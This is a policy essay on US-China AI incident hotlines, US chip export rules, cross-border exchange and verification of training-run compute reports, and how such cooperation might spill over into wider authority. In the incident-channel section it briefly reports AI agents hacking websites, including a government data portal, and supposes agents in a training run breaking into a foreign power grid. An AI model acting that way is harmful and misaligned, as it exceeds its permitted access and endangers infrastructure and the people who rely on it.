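The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they had no system for doing so in operation by mid-November 2026. President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to this at a summit in Washington in September. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI.

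*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the summit. In the second week of November, he said he expected the two sides to use their talks in Shenzhen to find ways of warning each other about safety problems, and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. If that happens, China will get from the United States roughly the kind of knowledge that members of the institutes' network already share.

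Reuters' sources also said that in September Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious incidents. It was not yet operational, they said, and the two governments still relied largely on senior officials contacting one another directly.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions the incident channel opening or an exchange of test methods. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

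Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. Who takes the call depends on the kind of incident. A theft would probably go to intelligence services and the police, an intrusion to cyber defence teams, and a crash to finance ministries and central banks. Whoever takes it also needs the authority to find out what a private company's systems are doing and have them stopped, possibly in the middle of the night.

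In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher the newspaper also cites, thinks a hotline could help if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. But he finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose agents in an American training run break into the network of a Chinese power company. Washington calls Beijing to say it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had planned the attack. To be believed, it might have to name the developer, say when the run began and when the developer halted it, and give the addresses the agents used, so that Chinese engineers could check these details against their own logs. Some of this information would belong in any training-run report. The channel might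 therefore carry it in an emergency, but only about one run, and only after something had gone wrong. The announced terms do not settle whether Beijing could keep the details afterwards and use them to learn about the developer.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in the same article, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Chips as a source of information

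The US government learns something about compute in other countries from export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which once planned to collect quarterly training-run reports, released a rule on remote access to AI chips, which means renting chips in someone else's data centre. The rule took effect on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times.

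A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. The companies in question are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI training, the threshold comes to:

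12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second = 7.5 × 10^17

That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives, citing TechCrunch. If a customer rented that much for a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) and achieved 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform:

C = 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

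This is just under the 10^25 FLOP at which a developer must notify the European Commission. The total would roughly double with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast. The licence threshold applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a linked group, so a Chinese company could use more compute without any supplier needing a licence if it rented smaller amounts from unconnected data centres.

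The rule brings the bureau information in several ways. The most systematic is a monthly report on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. Exports of advanced AI chips to these countries now need a licence, except when the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case the exporter must report each month's transactions instead. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents:

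- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its TPP and the quantity
- the date

An analyst could use the quantities and TPP figures from a year of these reports to calculate an upper limit on the training that one recipient's new chips could do. The reports leave out chips that arrived before the rule and don't record how the recipient uses the new ones.

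Suppliers must obtain, and be able to produce, information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies from the restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, the supplier is legally presumed to know of a prohibited use. The rule also covers customers elsewhere that train models for a company from a restricted country, as Holland & Knight point out, so it matters what a customer is training and for whom. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centre owners to get statements from customers about their use of the chips, including for model training. As a result, these companies will probably accumulate fragmentary information about training runs in their files.

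Almost all of this information goes from companies to a single government. A data centre in Brazil reports to its supplier, and the supplier reports to the US government. The summaries by National Law Review and Katten don't mention a copy going to the Brazilian authorities, so Brazil may know less than the United States about American companies' new AI chips in Brazil.

The rule does give other governments a reason to cooperate. When the bureau considers a licence for one of the five countries, it weighs how effective that country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with the bureau on enforcement. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. According to the same outlet, Malaysia's trade minister said a few days before the rule came out that data centres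 there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. That doesn't mean Malaysia will pass those figures to Washington, but exporting and importing governments could spot missing chips by comparing their records.

The legal basis for part of the rule is uncertain. The rule relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to claim wider authority than before, and notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access. If a court took a narrow view of the bureau's authority, it could weaken the controls on renting out chips already installed abroad. The monthly reports look safer because they concern physical shipments, which export law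 has always covered.

The United States has also begun to organise its partners around the chip trade. On 15 November 2026, the day before the bureau released its rule, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Some reports list nine, and the list in NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, taken from the Financial Times, omits Singapore. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on countries that might exploit their position.

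The declaration in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reaffirms the importance of cooperation in enforcing the signatories' "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government with its own export rules. The signatories intend to set up working groups on five proposed subjects, including supply chain cooperation and the security and resilience of AI. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said the agreement would let members share information on where supply chains need diversification, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. That could mean data on minerals or factory capacity, but not on who owns which chips. The signatories also promise to work together against smuggling of AI technology. If the declaration leads governments to share compute data, it will probably be for this purpose, because smuggled chips are difficult to trace without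 comparing sales and deliveries.

Members of the partnership were still subject to American controls. Within about a day of the signing, the bureau's rule imposed licence requirements on chips for Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some recipients. It also barred chip designers headquartered in Israel from qualifying as "authorized", one of the two approved categories. Governments in that position might wonder whether the United States would use any figures they shared to tighten the rules further.

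### Where training-run reports would fit

The public descriptions of these agreements do not include a standing exchange of training-run reports. One may exist in secret, and the Five Eyes alliance would be the obvious place for it. But the United States, which would matter most in such an exchange, has no regular training totals to contribute.

Suppose an American company fills a data centre in Malaysia with newly shipped chips, trains a large model there and sells access to it in Europe. The AI Office receives the training total, say 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the notice need not name the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security receives the number and performance of the chips but learns little or nothing about the run. Malaysia, if its minister's plan goes ahead, will have figures on chip imports and power use. An official with all these records could check the declared total against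 the hardware. The EU would need a confidentiality arrangement with each of the other two governments before the AI Office could share its confidential figure under Article 78(5).

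## What a full exchange of reports would contain and how it would be checked

One argument for exchanging training-run reports is that a developer can spread a run over several countries. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made this argument at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. He called for an international reporting regime covering AI developers and compute providers, the companies that run data centres and rent out chips. He said the regime would help detect attempts to avoid domestic regulation, such as "distributing system training between compute providers and across national boundaries", according to the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024).

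Trager conceded that companies that rent chips expect their provider to keep their business confidential, so he proposed reporting only metadata where possible. Metadata are facts about a computing job, such as who ran it, when, and how much compute it took, but not the code, the training data or the model itself. He also accepted that national security may require some exceptions.

### One training run in two countries

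Suppose two countries each require a report on any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A developer splits the training of the hypothetical model from earlier between the two countries, using 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The chip numbers below are based on 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
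| Chips rented for 60 days | 29,000 | 34,000 |
| Above the 10^26 threshold? | No | No |

Neither national authority sees a run large enough to report, although the two parts together exceed the threshold by 30 per cent. If the threshold applies to the whole model, an honest developer will add the two parts and report the total. The exchange is for cases in which the developer does not report the total.

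The developer could train in one country first and then move the unfinished model to the other. A model with 10^12 weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in under three minutes. Training at both sites at once is harder because the sites have to keep sending each other updates. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes, to be cautious, that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency.

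If the two governments only exchanged the reports their laws already require, they would have nothing to exchange about this run. To cover it, they would have to collect records of training above a lower level of compute, called a reporting floor, and apply the existing legal threshold to the combined total. With a floor of 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need to divide this run into at least 14 parts to keep all of it out of the records. But a lower floor would also require records from smaller companies whose models the law was never meant to cover.

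### The fewest fields that would match

Five fields would be enough to connect the two halves.

| Field | Record in Country A | Record in Country B | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with its ultimate parent | Company X | Company X | Officials cannot tell that both records concern one company |
| Run identifier | R-17 | R-17 | They have to add up everything the company trained |
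| Dates | 1 March to 29 April | 30 April to 28 June | They cannot see that one part follows the other, or check the compute against the time available |
| FLOP | 6 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | There is nothing to add |
| Site | Data centre in A | Data centre in B | They may count one job twice if the developer and the provider both report it |

The run identifier is the most important field, because large developers use so much compute on research that most of them would exceed 10^26 if their compute were totaled by company. It is also the easiest field to get wrong, deliberately or not. If developers choose their own identifiers, a developer can avoid attention by splitting a run in two and giving each half a different name.

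A national authority could instead issue the identifier when a developer registers a run, and providers could ask for it before renting out large numbers of chips, much as they would check notifications in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme. A developer might still register one run as two. Officials would then see two runs by the same company, one starting the day after the other ended, with a combined total above the threshold. That would justify questioning the company, but it would not prove that it had split one run, since it may have trained two separate models. To find out, someone would have to compare the model that left Country A with the one that training in Country B started from.

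One significant figure is precise enough for the FLOP count here, since it shows that runs of 6 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP total about 1.3 × 10^26. An order of magnitude, which is all that member states' authorities get from the EU's documentation form, is too coarse because two runs between 10^25 and 10^26 could total anything from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

### What each field gives away

The table lists these fields roughly from least to most sensitive. Some are much more sensitive than others, and several are not needed for the match.

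| Information | What a rival government or company could learn | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| National total of AI chips or training compute | The country's rough capacity and how fast it is growing | Very little |
| Whether a named developer passed 10^26 FLOP | Who is working on the largest models | Which companies are worth attacking |
| Total and dates of one run | Roughly what the model cost and when it may come out | When valuable new weights will exist |
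| Number and location of chips | Industrial or military capacity, and where it is vulnerable | Where to look for chips or weights |
| Names of a provider's customers | Who depends on which supplier, and which customers to win over | Whose accounts give access to large clusters |
| Model size, amount of data, architecture and code | How to get the same results without doing the research | Much of what is needed to build a copy |

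Where a field belongs depends partly on the country. Sharing a national total is harmless for a state whose companies publish their investments, but the total may be a secret in one that keeps most of its chips at military sites. The UN board warns that even basic facts about location or capacity can reveal other strategic information. It calls this the transparency-security tradeoff.

Fields can also reveal more together than separately. Anyone who knows a dense model's training compute and number of parameters can calculate how many tokens the developer trained it on. A competitor who knows the compute, the dates and the number of chips can work out the developer's utilisation, which indicates how well its engineers keep chips busy. The five-field record therefore leaves out the number of chips, but a government with an inventory of the site could still calculate utilisation.

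Governments could limit the damage by replacing the site's address with a code, or by releasing the record only after the run has finished. A delay protects the model's launch date, but it also prevents anyone from acting on a match before the model exists. Harack and colleagues list the length of such delays among the points states would have to negotiate.

National security exceptions are more difficult because they remove whole sites from the exchange. On the assumptions above, an exempt site with 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, two and a half times the threshold. If states declared at least a rounded number of exempt chips, other states could calculate the maximum compute those sites could use for training, but they would not know whether the chips were training anything.

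### Cloud providers as a second reporter

If governments exchanged only developers' reports, more governments would receive each company's own claims. A compute provider can report the same run from separate records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers already collect, based on published privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers.

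Providers hold a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, and records of what type of hardware the customer rented and for how long. They usually also monitor power use and traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. They normally cannot see a customer's code or data. Customers can falsify many personal details, but Heim and colleagues consider the technical billing records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter.

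The provider in Country A would know that it had rented out 29,000 chips for 60 days. Running at full speed, these could have performed at most 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. To estimate the actual number, the provider can assume 40 per cent utilisation, or measure utilisation from counters on the chips, the flow of data to and from their memory or, more roughly, their power use. This gives 6 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. They want providers to record the speed of the rented hardware as well as the total operations, because a customer that trains part of a model and then moves elsewhere will have a low total but need a very fast cluster.

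The total does not show whether the chips trained one large model or many small ones. Software can sometimes distinguish these cases from patterns of power use, memory traffic and communication between machines. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which such software classified AI workloads across ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy. However, most of the test data came from workloads the experimenters ran themselves on a limited range of hardware, so the software might be less accurate in a commercial data centre.

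Even 95 per cent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the reportable jobs and about 50 of the others, so roughly five out of six flags will be wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are running, compare the declaration with the software's result, and follow up unclear cases before going to a regulator.

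Providers are a useful second source only if they are independent of the developer. Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon, which supplied their compute. Heim and colleagues argue that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. Governments most need reports on the biggest training runs, but these runs often take place under such arrangements, so providers' reports on them may be the least reliable.

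Reporting across borders adds a legal problem. As one solution for allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government of the country where the customer is based. If Company X has its headquarters in Country A, the provider in Country B would send its record to Country A's authority, which could then add up both halves. Country B would have to accept that arrangement and might want information in return. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Training-run reports are somewhat easier to send, because privacy law usually protects information about companies less strictly than personal data.

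### Looking for chips that nobody declared

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check a reported compute total or find an undisclosed training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into confirming the compute uses that developers declare and ruling out large undeclared ones.

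Chip sales are a good place to start looking for undeclared uses, because few companies make advanced chips. If a country declares far fewer chips than its companies bought, its declarations are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in a general category for China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

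Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Anyone who had them all in usable clusters could carry out almost 16 runs like Company X's at once. Any one holder probably has far fewer, but sales records alone cannot rule out a hidden run the size of Company X's.

Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is. Epoch AI has located facilities containing about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

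Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but none below that size. They warn that this limit is based on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

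The smallest site that satellites can find reliably, with ten thousand chips running at 40 per cent utilisation, would pass the reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, more of the sites that could train a reportable model would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

Electricity records are more useful for checking a declared site than for identifying AI work, because a constant load of 10 megawatts might come from a data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the 29,000 chips in Country A should draw about 36 megawatts, plus cooling. If the meter showed 70 megawatts, the operator would have to explain the difference.

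These methods work less well against an owner who is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret buildings. That would cover new chips well, but the millions already sold would need an initial count, and their owners would have to cooperate.

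### Inspectors and the chip ledger

At declared sites, inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could begin immediately if governments granted access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology but depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

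The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, offers a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that the agency increasingly supplements inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. Under the draft, owners would have to switch off AI hardware if the available methods could not give enough assurance about what it was doing, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that it stayed off. Checking that a machine is off is easy and takes much less access than finding out what a running machine is computing.

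One approach is a ledger in which the data centre accounts for all its chip time. Verifiers do not have to explain every hour, as long as the unexplained remainder is small. The site in Country A had 1.74 million chip-days available during the 60 days. If verifiers are satisfied with entries covering 1.70 million, the remaining 40,000 chip-days could have produced about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, too little to change the result for this run.

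They also don't have to check every entry. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance of catching at least one false record in a random sample:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the share of records that are false and k is the number the verifier checks. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If one in a hundred is false, 300 checks give about the same chance.

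To check an entry, a verifier can repeat part of the work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model. The verifier picks two successive copies, resumes training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. Repeating 1 per cent of the work in Country A would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 chips. That is a modest amount of computing, but the verifier's computers need the developer's code, data and weights, which the developer and its government want to protect.

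### Checking a run without seeing it

Cryptography can reduce this problem. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to recover a file such as a set of model weights. If a developer hands over a hash today and the file next year, a verifier can tell whether it is the same file. Cryptographers call the hash a commitment.

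Harack and colleagues combine commitments with a neutral data centre that the participating states build and guard together. A check would go as follows:

1. Equipment at the developer's data centre hashes the data involved in its work, and only the hashes go to the verifier.
2. The developer keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The developer sends the matching data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
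5. Computers there confirm that the data fit the hashes, repeat the work or run another agreed test, and release only the result.

Neither government would see the data. Both sides would have to inspect the building, its chips and its software beforehand and keep monitoring them, because a hidden transmitter or a flaw in the code could expose the secrets of every company that took part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that small clusters would be enough, which would leave less equipment to inspect.

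The equipment that makes the hashes also has to be trustworthy. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would contain optical splitters, which are glass components that divide a beam of light without any processor. The data centre's owner could use them to watch everything that goes to the verifier and confirm that it consists only of correct hashes. Someone might hide information in spare fields in network messages, so the device would also overwrite those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together.

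This design would make it harder to do secret work in a data centre and send the results out, but it would not directly show what the chips were doing. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for sites that answer customers' queries, and it relies on inspectors to make sure no other cable leaves the building. Repeating AI computations exactly is also difficult, because small differences in the order of calculations can alter the output. A verifier must decide how much difference to allow, and any allowance leaves some room for cheating.

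Some recent chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run code they have both approved on data that neither shows the other. The UN board thinks it is probably not secure against everything a state could try. Future chips could also have built-in meters. Ansari describes a design that puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5 per cent, so the chip has room for them. The difficulty is making meters that the chip's owner cannot tamper with and that a foreign government can trust.

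The same tools could help establish whether Company X's two five-field records belong to one training run. The developer could commit to hashes of the weights that left Country A and of the weights that training in Country B started from. If the hashes matched, the records would belong to one run, and neither government would have seen the weights. Different hashes would not show that the runs were separate, since even a tiny change to the weights produces a new hash. In that case, the neutral data centre could compare the two sets of weights directly and report how similar they were.

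The governments could even use computers to match their records. Each government would submit its records in encrypted form, and the computers would reveal only whether any run passed 10^26 FLOP in total. Hashing the company names would not keep them secret, because there are so few large developers that anyone could hash every name and compare. The number of queries would also need a limit, because a government might otherwise submit invented records and use the results to gradually narrow down the other side's real figures.

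### What is ready, and what it might cost

Few of the more ambitious methods have got past the design stage.

| Method | Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records of compute providers | In everyday commercial use | Deployable now, according to Ansari |
| Inspections and chip counts | Possible with existing means | Could start at once, given access, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
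| Power monitoring | Works as a rough check | Deployable now for coarse detection, according to Ansari |
| Software that classifies workloads | Tested by researchers | Usable with cooperative customers, but needs more engineering to resist evasion, according to Ansari |
| Confidential computing | On sale in some recent chips | Needs stronger security for use between rival states |
| Device that hashes a data centre's traffic | Design | A demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
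| Secure processor added to existing chips | Design | Under two years to design and test, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Meters inside new chips | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely, according to Ansari |
| Neutral data centre | Proposal | Possible within a few years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |

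The estimates for hardware deserve some scepticism because they mostly come from researchers who want governments to invest in verification, and because a demonstration model is a long way from equipment that two rival states would trust in hundreds of buildings. The experts behind the UN board's brief disagreed widely about hardware verification. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

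External devices look more promising than new chips for the next few years. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce and install them in as little as several months. New chips take years to replace old ones, and after a chip leaves the factory nobody can examine its whole structure without destroying it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even perfect monitors at every declared site would provide no information about a site that nobody has found.

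Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This is fairly cautious, since they assume rapid progress in algorithms and easy training across many sites. The five-year estimate also depends on governments paying for the work before they have an agreement that needs it.

With present methods, the two governments in the example could exchange the five fields, compare them with the providers' bills and send inspectors to count the chips. If Company X insisted that it had trained two separate models, the governments would probably have to ask for access to the weights.

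## How technical cooperation might lead to wider political authority

An office that matches training-run records will sometimes find a question it cannot answer from them, such as whether Company X trained one model or two. Its member governments could then authorise it to ask for the weights, or they could leave the question open. Political scientists have argued since the 1940s about which choice governments tend to make. Their theories come mostly from Europe's experience with coal, steel and trade.

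### A separate body for each task

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, set out functionalism in a 1943 pamphlet. He wanted states to cooperate one task at a time. Railways might need a continental body and aviation a global one, each with only the authority its task required. He distrusted plans for a world federation because he expected governments to quarrel over the constitution before they had solved any practical problem. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), he complained that reformers preferred fighting over a theory to working together on a problem, and said that he himself represented "an anxiety" rather than a theory.

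On this principle, an office that counts compute would have authority only over counting. If governments later wanted audits, they would set up a separate body suited to that task, perhaps with different members.

Mitrany assumed that the experts in such bodies could work out the right policy from the task itself, which he called technical self-determination. Critics find this naive and undemocratic. *International functionalism and democracy* partly defends him by arguing that functionalism does not need this assumption. The critics have a point about compute. Competent engineers could defend either answer to the seemingly technical question of whether to count private synthetic data, and the choice can decide whether a law applies to a developer.

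### Why one task might lead to another

Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries created a common market for those products in 1952. *The Uniting of Europe* (Haas, 1958) credited the Community with the "power to redirect the loyalties and expectations of political actors". By 1958 the same six countries had founded the European Economic Community, which covered trade in general, and another community for atomic energy. His explanation became known as neofunctionalism. Haas looked at what companies, trade unions, officials and the new body's staff would want once cooperation had started, whereas Mitrany had looked at what a task required.

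*International Integration*, an encyclopedia entry by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, defines spillover as a process that begins with cooperation on one task, separate from other political concerns. The people who depend on this cooperation find that the common body lacks the powers to achieve the original aim, and they ask governments to give it more. They may do so only to get the most out of the first agreement, without sharing any wish for a united Europe.

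Later scholars distinguished three kinds of spillover. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, describe them and the conditions each one needs.

Functional spillover occurs when governments cannot do one task well without taking on another. A common market in coal and steel works badly if national transport rules obstruct the movement of raw materials, so there was pressure for a common transport policy too. Later, EU countries planned to stop checking travellers at the borders between them. Each would then depend on its neighbours' checks at the outer border, so governments moved towards common rules on visas and asylum. Niemann and Schmitter stress that such pressure works only if officials find it convincing. Officials accepted the argument about border checks almost without question, although people had always been able to slip across the internal borders.

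The opportunities for functional spillover multiply as a body takes on more subjects. With n subjects, the number of possible links between pairs of them is:

L = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A body that covers a single narrow subject has no links between subjects. One that covers four has 6 possible links between pairs of subjects, and one that covers eight has 28, though many of these links will be too weak to matter.

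Political spillover occurs when interest groups and national officials take their demands to the new body. Large European companies lobbied for the EU's single market in the 1980s because one set of rules would suit them better than twelve. Companies tend to make such demands when the gains are large and easy to see, and when they have had time to learn how the body works. In talks on trade in services in 1996–97, they gave little support to wider EU powers because the rules were complicated and the stakes seemed low. Officials who meet in the same committees for years may also get used to looking for joint solutions, though this is much less likely if they distrust an important member or if the subject becomes publicly controversial.

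Cultivated spillover comes from the body's own staff, who draft proposals, choose when to present them, and arrange bargains in which each government makes a concession and gets something in return. Haas observed that such bargains usually enlarged an institution's mandate. The European Commission helped extend common rules to telecommunications and air transport this way. But it had little influence in the 1996–97 trade talks, where it was divided internally, asked for too much, and lacked the backing of any powerful member state.

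In 1958 Haas thought spillover was more or less automatic, and he expected a European political community within about twelve years. He was more careful in the encyclopedia entry, where he wrote that "there is nothing inevitable in it". For cooperation to spread, the first task has to be specific and economically important. Uniform road signs are specific but too trivial to lead to wider cooperation. He found that cooperation on defence and armaments spread less readily than common markets, and that organisations whose members differed greatly in power or political system rarely worked well. He also saw that if cooperation grew unexpectedly, governments might decide that the original agreement was a mistake and pull back, and he saw little reason to think this less likely than further integration.

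### From counting rules to consequences

None of these papers covers compute reports, so the following chain extrapolates from their three mechanisms. Its four stages are common counting rules, common thresholds, audits and consequences. Suppose ten governments set up a small office whose only job is to write the counting rules, including one on synthetic data.

Functional spillover would extend cooperation from counting rules to thresholds. At this stage, all ten governments calculate the same total for the same model, but some require reports above 10^25 FLOP and others above 10^26. When a developer splits a run between two countries, the country with the higher threshold may have no record of its half, so the two halves cannot be matched. Officials therefore ask for a common threshold. The thresholds will soon diverge again if each government lowers its own at a different pace as algorithms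 improve. The simplest remedy is to let the office propose a revision every year for all ten.

Political spillover could lead from shared thresholds to shared audits. Suppose a developer's true total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but it reports 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The error is 25 per cent, within the 30 per cent that the European Commission tolerates, so the developer can claim to have made an honest estimate. Its competitors have paid for safety tests and paperwork that it has avoided. Instead of complaining to their own governments, which cannot inspect a foreign data centre, they now ask the common office to check every developer by the same method. Companies that work in several of the ten countries also have a reason to want a shared audit, because it would cost them less than several national ones.

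The last step, from audits to consequences, would depend on cultivated spillover. For example, auditors might find a run that used three times the declared compute, and the host government might do nothing. The office's director could not fine the developer, but she could circulate a list of unresolved findings, propose a deadline for answering them, and suggest that members stop selling chips to any site that misses it. To win over the reluctant government, she could offer a longer deadline and keep its name out of the public version of the list. Each government would still decide for itself whether to block a sale, but it would follow a procedure that the staff wrote.

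The pressure to extend cooperation is strongest in the early steps. Governments cannot reliably match the two halves of a run unless they agree on how to count compute and which runs to record. An audit, by contrast, is useful even without an agreed penalty, because a government that learns of a false report can respond on its own. The final step, agreeing on penalties, therefore depends much more on skilful staff and willing members than on technical need.

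### Wider, deeper or back again

Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, rejected the idea that cooperation must either grow or stand still. He distinguished between scope, the range of subjects a common body covers, and level, the amount of decision-making power it has over them. According to Malamud's summary of the scheme, spillover raises both and "spill-back" lowers both. Other combinations are possible. The compute examples in this table are again extrapolations.

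| Outcome | Scope | Level | What it could look like for compute reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Rises | Rises | The office also covers chip sales and may set thresholds |
| Spill-around | Rises | Unchanged | Governments create separate bodies for chip smuggling, incidents and model tests, each without power over its members |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Rises | The office still handles only training-run reports but may now inspect |
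| Muddle-about | Rises | Falls | Staff discuss more subjects while governments take back decisions |
| Spill-back | Falls | Falls | Members stop sending some reports and ignore the common threshold |

The entry for "muddle-about" follows Stumpf in *The further development of Neofunctionalism*. Niemann and Schmitter use the term more loosely, for governments that try to keep cooperation going without changing its institutions.

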